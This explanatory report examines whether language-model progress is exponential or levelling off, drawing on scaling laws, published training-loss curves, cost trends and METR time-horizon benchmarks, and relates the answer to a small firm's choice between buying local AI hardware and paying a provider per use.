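# Is AI progress exponential or nearing a plateau, and what does the answer mean for buying hardware?

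## The question and the terms it needs

A language model is a program that produces text and code by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Firms use these models to answer questions, read documents, write software and carry out longer tasks on a computer. The models have improved quickly for several years. They may keep improving at a steady or rising pace, as the number of transistors on a chip kept growing for decades, or they may level off. Anyone who buys hardware to run them is assuming one or the other, knowingly or not.

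A firm of ten people that wants a model to read contracts and help with programming can pay a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic for each piece of text that goes in or comes out, or it can buy a machine and run models in its own office. One such machine is the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer from the chip maker Nvidia. A version with 64 gigabytes (GB) of memory, half as much as the original, starts at $4,999, according to Kampman (2026) in *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*. Nvidia cut the memory because it was struggling to keep the machine anywhere near its launch price, according to Funk (2026) in *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases*. The technology blog Digital Matters reports in *Local AI Hardware Prices Nearly Doubled in 2026* (2026) that desktop machines across the market face the same price pressure because they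 use the memory that AI data centres are buying up, while the prices that providers charge have held or fallen.

Paying by use is the better deal at today's prices, but the firm would keep the machine for years, so the choice also depends on how AI progresses. If the firm's work soon needs models too large for the machine, the $4,999 will have bought very little. If progress levels off, a machine that is good enough now will stay good enough. Progress could also continue and reach small models, which would make the machine more useful after the firm has bought it. The provider's price may change too. If the price for the same quality of answer falls fivefold in a year, a monthly bill of $500 becomes $100, and the machine saves the firm a fifth of what it did before.

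### How developers make language models, and how others run them

A language model consists mostly of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in July 2024, has 8 billion of them. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text trillions of times, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right token more probable.

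Developers then apply reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as a mathematics or programming problem, and a program or a human rater scores them. The algorithm then makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. Reinforcement learning is part of a wider stage called post-training. *AI Safety* (2026) quotes the second International AI Safety Report, which attributes a growing share of recent improvement to that stage. Much of that share comes from reasoning models, which generate long intermediate working before they answer. The research group Epoch AI dates the first of them, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, to September 2024. The extra working costs money because every token takes computation.

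Inference means running a finished model. Developers pay for training once, but somebody pays for inference every time the model is used. The firm is deciding where to run inference.

An office machine can run only open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Developers of closed models keep the parameters private and sell access. In the data behind Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. The gap is 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. This comparison includes open-weight models of every size, and the largest do not fit on a desktop, so those that do may trail by more.

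To run at a useful speed, a model needs all its parameters to fit in the machine's fast memory at once. Quantization shrinks the parameters by storing each one in fewer bits, commonly 4 instead of the original 16. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gives the example of Qwen3.6 27B, whose 27 billion parameters take up about 15 GB at 4 bits. According to the article, 4-bit quantization usually lowers quality by one to three points on a test index where this model scores 46.

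### Three kinds of fixed hardware

The DGX Spark is a general machine. Its memory and speed are fixed at purchase, but the owner can replace the model on it whenever a better one appears. NVIDIA's *DGX Spark Available October 15* lists 128 GB of memory for the original version and support for models of up to 200 billion parameters. Halving the memory roughly halves that limit. Laptops with a lot of memory and desktops with a gaming graphics card are also general machines.

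A data-centre chip can also load new models, but its owner is usually a company that rents it out by the hour. Nvidia's H100 is the standard example. Epoch AI puts its purchase price at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. The owner cares less about which models the chip can hold than about what customers will pay for an hour of it, and newer chips put downward pressure on that hourly price. By Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent at the end of 2025 on Nvidia's later GB300 bought 2.3 times as much computing power as a dollar spent on an H100. An H100 bought in 2023 can still do everything it did then, but it may not earn as much.

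The least flexible hardware has one model built in. In February 2026 the Canadian company Taalas presented a chip, the HC1, with Llama 3.1 8B wired into the silicon. Its co-founder Bajic reports in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that the chip produces 17,000 tokens a second for each user, nearly ten times the speed of the fastest competitor by the company's own comparison. He also reports that it costs a twentieth as much to build and uses a tenth of the power. A finished chip can run only its one model, as the technology news site SiliconANGLE points out, though owners can adapt that model to a task by adding small sets of extra parameters.

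How much that matters depends on how fast models age. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, noted that the model dated from July 2024, so it was already 19 months old when the chip came out. It scores 115 on the ECI, compared with 156 for the best model of February 2026. Bajic concedes that it is not at the leading edge, and adds that Taalas compressed the parameters to a mix of 3 and 6 bits, which reduced quality somewhat. Taalas tries to keep up with newer models by making new chips quickly. Only two of the chip's hundred-odd layers change from one model to the next, and a new design takes about two months. This keeps the company's product range current but doesn't help customers who have already bought the old chip. Even so, AMD (2026), Nvidia's main competitor in graphics chips, announced in August that it had agreed to acquire Taalas and planned to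 combine the technology with its own processors.

### Moore's law

People who expect AI to keep improving often cite Moore's law, usually loosely. Its modern form is the observation that the number of transistors on an integrated circuit doubles about every two years, at little extra cost.

Moore's law was originally narrower. Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, started from manufacturing costs. Putting more components on one piece of silicon makes each cheaper because they share the silicon and its package, but past a certain point crowding ruins so many circuits that the cost per component rises again. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, estimated that the cost per component was lowest at 50 components that year. He found that this number had been doubling roughly every year and expected it to keep doing so for at least ten years,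 reaching 65,000 in 1975. He had only five data points, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, a short history of the law. In 1975 Moore slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. The physicist and engineer Carver Mead gave the law its name, and the industry came to plan around it, which helped make it come true.

Moore's law describes the growth in the number of components manufacturers have fit on a chip. It is not a law of physics, and it does not describe speed. Moore noted that smaller circuits could run faster for the same power, and for a long time they did, but that benefit largely ended around 2005 while transistor counts kept rising. Gains in energy efficiency slowed too. Computations per unit of energy had doubled about every 1.6 years for half a century, but after 2000 they doubled about every 2.6 years.

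Moore's law also doesn't determine what a buyer pays. Moore's argument included cost per component, but the price of a whole computer depends on many other things, as memory buyers have found in 2026. An older Epoch AI table of published estimates lists separate doubling times of 2 years for Moore's law and 2.32 years for the computing power that a dollar buys in ordinary processors.

Moore's law describes the number of transistors on a chip, which can be counted, not intelligence. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* compares the two anyway. The best open-weight model for a particular laptop went from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index between May 2024 and May 2026, and the article presents this as a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, more than twice as fast as Moore's law. The improvement is real, but the doubling time means little, because a score of 40 is not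 twice the intelligence of a score of 20, just as 40 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 20. The firm that publishes the index also changed its scale twice in those two years, which can alter the ratio between two scores, and so the doubling time, without any change in the models.

### Shapes of growth

Four curve shapes come up throughout the debate. In the formulas, *y* is the quantity measured, *t* is time, and *y₀* is the starting value of *y*.

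- Exponential growth is growth by a constant factor in each equal period, so that the doubling time *T* stays the same: y(t) = y₀ × 2^(t/T).
- In faster-than-exponential growth the doubling time itself shrinks. A simple case is y(t) = y₀ / (1 − t/c), where each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The formula reaches infinity at time *c*, which no real quantity can do, so it can describe only a stretch of history.
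- An S-curve, also called a sigmoid or logistic curve, looks exponential at first, slows after a midpoint *m* and approaches a ceiling *K*: y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where *r* is the early growth rate.
- A plateau is a lasting fall of growth towards zero on a stated measure: y(t + 1) − y(t) ≈ 0, year after year. Every S-curve ends in one.

An S-curve and an exponential look alike early on, when telling them apart would be most useful to forecasters. Suppose two quantities both start at 1 and at first double about once a year, but one of them has a ceiling of 100. After three years they are at 8 and 7.5, a difference small enough to be lost in ordinary measurement error. After five years they are at 32 and 24, and after ten at 1,024 and 91. Forecasters can therefore learn little from fitting curves to early data about where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

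The ECI of the best models has been rising in roughly a straight line, which is none of these four shapes. Whether that counts as slow or fast depends on how much practical difference a point on the index makes.

### Four quantities that people call "AI progress"

The phrase "AI is improving exponentially" can refer to at least four things, and each bears on the firm's decision in its own way.

The best capability available is what the strongest current model can do, whatever it costs to run. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, as updated in November 2026, the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without that technique. Most headlines are about this kind of progress, but it affects the firm only to the extent that its work needs the strongest models, which it can only rent.

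The price of a given capability is the cost of reaching a fixed test score. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token at the time, for tests of science, mathematics and software engineering between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task and the score, but it tracked the price per token. Reasoning models use far more tokens per answer, so the estimate of 5 to 10 is the better guide to an actual bill. That estimate applies to a customer who is content with the same quality each year. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the newest top models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year.

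The capability obtainable from a given machine is what the best model that fits on it can do. The laptop whose score rose from 10 to 47 is an example. Its maximum memory stayed at 128 GB, and although data moved through that memory about 50% faster by the end, nearly all of the gain came from better models. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single top gaming graphics card could run models that matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag may be longer because developers of small models tend to tune them to the tests.

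Computing power per dollar determines how much computing a later buyer gets for the same money. For AI chips, it has grown by about 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years, according to Epoch AI. That figure uses the peak speeds manufacturers list, and speeds on real workloads can differ a good deal.

One of these can stall while another grows. From 2023 to mid-2024, computing power per dollar rose by only 6% a year, which an observer might have called a plateau. Yet the best ECI score rose over much the same period, from 126 for GPT-4 to 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Then a new generation of chips took over, and computing power per dollar roughly doubled in a year. The best capability can also rise largely because users spend more on each answer. On a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, Gundlach and colleagues found that progress was about half as fast once they held the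 cost of running the test fixed.

They found that prices still fell by a factor of about three a year after they set aside cheaper hardware and used open-weight models to remove most of the effect of competition between providers. They attributed the remaining fall to better algorithms. This matters to the firm because cheaper chips help only future buyers, while better algorithms can also improve a machine already in the office, if somebody releases the resulting model with open weights and in a size that fits.

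## What scaling laws and training loss show

Training loss is the average error a language model makes when it predicts the next token of a text. Researchers have tracked it for longer than any benchmark now in use, and it has the best-developed mathematical theory of any measure of AI progress. If gains from pretraining were slowing, the slowdown should appear in training loss first. The leading developers kept their loss figures secret for years, but OpenAI published its figures in November 2026 and Anthropic did the same two weeks later.

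Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The negative natural logarithm of that probability is 1.39 if the probability is 25%, 0.69 if it is 50%, and 0 if it is 100%. The loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, is the average of these values over every token in a text. A lower loss is better, but it can't reach zero because the first three words don't determine whether the next is "chocolate" or "cycling". Researchers normally measure loss on held-out text, which was not in the training data, because a model could otherwise score well by memorising.

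### The scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that connects a model's loss to its size and to the amount of text in its training. Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, published an influential set for language models in 2020. The best-known version came two years later from Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

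L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- *L* is the loss.
- *N* is the number of parameters in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens in its training text.
- *E* is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an infinitely large model with unlimited text.
- *A* and *a* describe the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. *A* sets how large that extra loss is, and *a* sets how quickly it shrinks as *N* grows.
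- *B* and *b* do the same for the limited amount of text.

Everything above *E* is the reducible loss, the part that developers can do something about.

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted the formula to the results. They concluded that developers had been building models too large for the amount of training text. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which was four times as large and had taken about as much computation to train.

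That conclusion has held up better than the published constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) recovered the data points from a figure in the original paper and fitted the formula again. They found that the original margins of error were far too narrow. Margins that small would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. Their corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366.

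With these values one can work out what progress costs. Halving the size term, A/N^a, takes 2^(1/0.348) times as many parameters, or about 7.3 times. Halving the text term, B/D^b, takes 2^(1/0.366) times as much text, or about 6.7 times. The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to parameters multiplied by tokens, so halving the whole reducible loss takes about 49 times as much computation. (The exponents in the original paper, 0.34 and 0.28, would have made it about 91 times.)

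The improvement is even smaller as a share of total loss. For a model of Chinchilla's size and amount of training text, the corrected formula gives a loss of 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Using 49 times as much compute would lower the total to about 1.90, a 4% reduction.

### Diminishing returns and steady progress

Developers have kept lowering the loss because their budgets have grown and researchers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. On a fixed budget, they would soon have to stop. Suppose that the computation in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year and that better algorithms make each unit of it three times as effective each year. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows twelvefold a year, and the reducible loss halves about every 19 months. Without the better algorithms, it would halve about every 34 months. If computation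 stopped growing and algorithms stopped improving, the loss would stop falling.

When effective compute grows exponentially, the reducible loss falls by the same percentage each year. The scaling law doesn't predict how long that growth will last, so it is compatible with either side of the debate about a plateau.

When reducible loss halves at regular intervals, from 0.16 to 0.08 to 0.04, each drop is smaller than the last. Under the scaling law, exponential growth in effective compute should therefore produce a loss curve that gradually flattens over time. If the curve gets steeper, either effective compute has started growing faster or something outside the formula has changed.

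A machine's memory limits the *N* of the models it can run. With the corrected constants, a model with 8 billion parameters has 0.17 of extra loss because of its size, compared with 0.08 for one with 70 billion, and no amount of text removes it. Developers already train small models on a great deal of text. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, where Hoffmann and colleagues recommended about 20. By the formula, the limited amount of text adds only about 0.03 to its loss, so more text of the same kind would hardly help. Most further improvement has to come from things the formula holds constant, such as better text and training methods, or from work after pretraining. These constants describe DeepMind's text and methods of 2022, so they are a guide to proportions, not to the actual loss of a current model.

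### Why loss does not say which abilities appear

Loss is averaged over all tokens, and most are easy to predict, such as the second half of a common phrase or a closing bracket in a program. A fall from 1.97 to 1.90 makes little difference for these, but it can matter for the few tokens that are both hard and important, such as the digit that completes a calculation.

Small changes in error rate also add up over a long task. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins the result, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes the task 13% of the time. Halving the error rate, to 99% accuracy per step, raises that to 37%, and halving it again raises it to 61%. A user would see the model go from mostly failing to mostly succeeding, even though its error rate fell smoothly and each halving took more compute than the last. Gains eventually level off, because a model that already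 finishes 95% of the time has little room to improve on that task. Mistakes matter less in real tasks, where a model can notice them and go back, but S-curves like this are common in tests of single skills.

A forecaster can't use any of this to predict the loss at which a model will be able to review a contract. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who responded to OpenAI's chart by pointing out that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level. Researchers can match abilities to losses afterwards, but they have had much less success predicting them in advance.

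### The claim that pretraining had hit a wall

In late 2024, some people inside and outside the industry concluded that larger pretraining runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains. The Information, a technology news site, reported in November that OpenAI employees had tried the company's next large model, code-named Orion, and found that it improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company, told Reuters the same month that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. His statement carried weight because few people had done more to promote scaling. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had argued since 2022 that deep learning was hitting a wall, took the reports as confirmation.

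Sutskever explained at the NeurIPS machine learning conference that December that computing power keeps growing, but the supply of text does not keep up because there is only one internet. Researchers at Epoch AI had estimated earlier in 2024 that developers would use up the public stock of human-written text between 2026 and 2032.

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It was the company's largest model and very expensive to use, yet the much cheaper reasoning model o3-mini beat it on hard math and science tests. This convinced many observers that the gains from building larger models were shrinking. In November 2025, Sutskever described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling that had ended and would be followed by an age of research.

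The disappointment and the shortage of text are separate arguments for a plateau, and the disappointment is weaker evidence than it looks. Under the corrected scaling law, ten times the computation removes only about a third of the reducible loss, so a model could be exactly as good as the law implied and still disappoint somebody who expected another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The shortage of text is a more serious problem, because the text term stops shrinking if *D* cannot grow. But developers can still improve the text they have, generate more with other models, or find methods that learn more from each token. In 2025 outsiders could not tell how well any of this was working, because the figures were secret. Raschka argued throughout that year that pretraining was not plateauing and had merely become boring, while reinforcement learning took the attention.

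### OpenAI's loss figures

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the missing figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026. He wanted developers to use loss as a common measure for safety standards, and he proposed limits that they would agree not to cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. He acknowledged that the data gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, which is some reason to take the data seriously.

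The figures cover 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Each gives the loss of the base model, meaning the model as it stands after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, on a fixed set of held-out text. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 of about 0.91. Recent models are below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms per token, as in Raschka's explanation, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then to more than 45%. (This is a geometric average, which counts confident mistakes heavily.)

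Cotra, Denain and Cunningham's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss. The lines meet in February 2026. Before then the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and afterwards by about 0.156 a year, or seven times as fast. The fit leaves out an unreleased model. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a report on a Swedish technology news site.

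Loss fell from 0.99 to 0.91 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were released only a few months apart. Mowshowitz points out that it then changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The loss figures support people who said in 2024 that pretraining at OpenAI had stalled.

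They overestimated how general and how lasting it was. GPT-4.5 reached a loss of about 0.876, clearly better than GPT-4's, so a larger model still predicted text better, much as the scaling law implies, but it wasn't worth the price. Anthropic's loss kept falling during the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat, as METR noted after Anthropic released its own curve. OpenAI's loss began falling again in 2026 with GPT-5.3, which would not have happened if a shortage of text had stopped progress for good.

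The reason it fell so fast is less clear. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart, the company had a new base model called Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research bearing fruit at once. On this reading, OpenAI applied its backlog of ideas and trained a few successively larger models on computing power it had already accumulated, making two or three years of ordinary progress in a few months. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation.

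Alternatively, the underlying pace of research may have risen, perhaps because AI now does part of the work. If the cause is a backlog, the loss should return to a slower decline once the backlog runs out, whereas faster research could keep the loss falling quickly. Nine months of data from one company aren't enough to show which explanation is right.

METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less distinct than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic had no flat stretch beforehand. This fits a milder speed-up at both companies, with OpenAI also catching up. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), on a Chinese news site, reports that Anthropic's newest internal model, from November, extends the fall well beyond its released models. The site also reports a statement by Sam McCandlish, now at Anthropic, that most of the Claude models released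 in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than outsiders had assumed. Much of Anthropic's recent improvement must then have come from better methods rather than scale, and better methods can also improve what a fixed machine can do.

### Objections to the measurements

OpenAI took its held-out text from its own code. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord objected that a company that sells coding tools has good reason to keep adding code to its training data, which would make its models better at predicting code but not necessarily anything else. He also worried more generally that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts that it is, but notes that OpenAI says it held out only a small amount of text.

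Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested the objection about code on 19 open-weight models. He measured their loss on program code, on web pages and on a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of results agreed closely, and the choice between them made little difference to his analysis. That is reassuring, although the models' developers may have changed their training data less than OpenAI did.

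Another possible problem is a change in the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. OpenAI switched to a new one between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for it. Loss is an average per token, so it depends on how the text is divided. If the new tokenizer divides the same file into 5% fewer tokens, each token contains more text on average and is harder to predict. A model with a loss of 0.91 under the old tokenizer would then score about 0.96 under the new one without being any worse. That 0.05 difference equals more than two years of progress at the slow rate. An uncorrected switch could therefore have hidden real improvement between GPT-4 and its successors, making the flat stretch look flatter than it was. It could not explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again. Ivanov avoided the problem by converting his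 figures to a form that does not depend on the tokenizer.

The chart can't show how close pretraining is to its limit, because nobody knows the floor, *E*, for the loss on OpenAI's code. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki lists this among the weaknesses of his proposal. Suppose the loss falls from 0.90 to 0.80. If the floor is 0.7, this fall halves the reducible loss, which takes about 49 times the effective compute by the corrected exponents, and only another 0.1 remains. If the floor is 0.5, the same fall takes only about five times the effective compute, and three quarters of the reducible loss remains.

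Raschka asks for the same chart with training computation instead of the date on the horizontal axis. That would help here too, because the scaling law relates loss to computation. A chart by date mixes the effects of larger budgets, better methods, and decisions about when to train a large model.

Most of these objections cast more doubt on the exact numbers than on the overall pattern. Anthropic also saw an acceleration, though a milder one, on different data, so the fall in 2026 is unlikely to be purely an artefact of OpenAI's code.

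### GPT-4o and o3

Even a perfect measurement of loss would leave out much of what has happened since 2024. OpenAI's reasoning models are the clearest example. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the losses and capability scores below. The losses are OpenAI's, and the scores come from Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

| Model | Loss of the base model | Capability score |
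|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI improved the pretraining but left out the training in long reasoning, and the model scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o. So better pretraining raised capability, but in this period reinforcement learning raised it by about twice as much.

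A base model's loss can't capture how well a reasoning model works through a problem. In its working, a reasoning model can try an approach, find a contradiction and start again, and reinforcement learning makes it better at this. Researchers measure loss by giving the model the correct text up to some point, checking its prediction of the next token, and then doing the same for the token after that, so they test only single predictions on text somebody else wrote.

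This is also why the wall claim misled people who took it as a forecast for AI in general. The ECI of the best models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) shows that OpenAI's models accounted for the change. OpenAI's pretraining loss was hardly moving at the time. A buyer who looked only at pretraining would have expected a plateau just as the models' measured capability was rising faster.

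### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief scientist, responded to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included Anthropic's loss curve. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, for instance for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objected to using it alone as a limit. The two companies measure loss on different text and in different units, so readers can compare the shapes of their curves but not the heights.

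Kaplan's main argument is that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. Along with OpenAI's models, he used Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. Faisal reports his view that a given loss indicates roughly the least a model can do. Developers can also change the loss by how they set up training or format the test, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary on a Japanese news site. Larsen and colleagues make a similar point by imagining a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would do terribly on any ordinary text because it would give no probability to words containing that letter. Kaplan also warned that a cap on loss would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller base models, which could be more dangerous. He would rather track several measures together,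 including a capability score such as the ECI and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

Kaplan has an interest here, since his company competes with OpenAI and has its own ideas about how to slow down, but his examples rest largely on figures that OpenAI published. They show that flat loss is poor evidence of flat capability, but not that falling loss is unimportant. Lower loss probably explains GPT-4.5's 10-point gain.

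In 2026, loss at OpenAI began to fall several times faster, which would normally suggest that capability sped up too. Yet METR reported on 5 December that neither the ECI nor its own capability index changed trend at that time. In the note that Techkoll summarises, three METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, and that the balance between this skill and raw prediction has shifted from one OpenAI model to the next. This is a hypothesis, published in a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. It also seems to require a coincidence, because gains from longer reasoning would have had to slow down at about the time pretraining sped up. A buyer should be wary of taking the factor of seven as a forecast that models will soon improve seven times as fast.

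Ivanov estimated how much improvement comes from outside pretraining. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026 and ranging from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and predicted each one's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. Together, they accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. For models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points for each year of later release (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that improvement did not depend on better pretraining.

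These are the models closest to what an office could run on its own machine, which makes the estimate more relevant to a buyer than OpenAI's curve. But the developers in Ivanov's sample were improving their base models throughout, so the estimate doesn't mean that half the progress would continue if pretraining stopped. Ivanov is unsure whether the same rate would hold if progress came only from post-training and longer reasoning.

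## What benchmark trends show

A benchmark scores finished models on a fixed set of tasks, so it reflects the effects of reinforcement learning and long reasoning, which training loss does not measure. But a test that separated the best models of 2023 is usually too easy for those of 2026, so researchers combine many tasks into one measure to follow progress over several years. Most of the debate about a plateau relies on two of these measures, METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's ECI. The time horizon has grown exponentially, while the ECI has risen in roughly two straight lines, the second steeper than the first.

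### How METR computes a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The length is the time a skilled human needs, and the time the model takes doesn't matter. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe the procedure in detail:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly from software engineering, each with written instructions and a program that scores the result. Some are as small as looking up a fact, while others involve writing a function or training a classifier. The version of January 2026 has 228 tasks.
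2. Software engineers attempt the tasks against the clock, typically about four attempts per task. The geometric mean of the successful attempts becomes the task's human time, *t*. For 29% of the tasks METR could not get a valid measurement, usually because too few people succeeded, and it uses an expert's value instead.
3. Each model attempts the tasks several times without help, and the scoring program records success or failure.
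4. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that relates the probability of success, *p*, to the human time: ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t). Here α reflects how able the model is, and β how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer.
5. At p = 50% the left side of the equation is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β. The time horizon is therefore 2^(α/β).

Suppose the fit for a model gives α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, with time in minutes. Its 50% horizon is 2^7, or 128 minutes. By the same curve, the model completes 86% of 16-minute tasks and 14% of 17-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is 26 minutes.

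A firm that wants contracts read correctly cares more about the 80% figure, or a 99% one, than the 50% figure. METR can't measure very high reliability well. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West, Becker et al., 2025), which introduced the method, explains that a horizon at 95% or 98% would require a very large set of tasks with almost no scoring errors. The 80% figure also depends heavily on the slope of the fitted curve. In March 2026, METR (2026) found that a technical setting in its fitting had made all the curves slightly too shallow, which had generally lowered the 80% horizons and raised the 50% horizons of strong models.

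Nguyen and Fithian's analysis suggests that a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours mostly has some two-hour tasks it can do and others it can't, rather than an even chance on each. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than the 50% figure implies. In the data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts are all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each attempt were an independent draw at the fitted probability.

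The human times are approximate too. The people METR timed knew much less about the code than an employee would, which probably lengthened their times, but they were also more skilled than the average software engineer, which shortened them. The tasks are also all self-contained, whereas most human projects lasting months involve collaboration, as METR (2026) pointed out in January, so a months-long horizon would not mean that a model could take over such a project.

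### A shorter doubling time

METR takes the best models at each date and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons. The slope gives the doubling time. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, revised the task set, which now has 31 tasks that take a human eight hours or longer, up from 14. The doubling time stayed at 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but was 131 days from 2023 onwards and 89 days from 2024 onwards. The table gives METR's January estimates, followed by a later one that Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) after joining METR.

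| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

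By then the tasks were almost too easy to measure the models' progress. METR added no models to the old chart after Claude Mythos in May, and on 20 November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Drawing on The Information's reporting, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon is now doubling about every 3.6 months and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about a working week. The models did worse on tasks that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

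Doubling every 196 days makes the horizon a little under four times as long after a year, while doubling every 3.6 months makes it ten times as long. That is a large difference, but it would be wrong to conclude that progress sped up again during 2026. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which lies between METR's January estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. The faster pace began around 2024 and has roughly held. (Some news reports of the update say that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. That was the later rate.)

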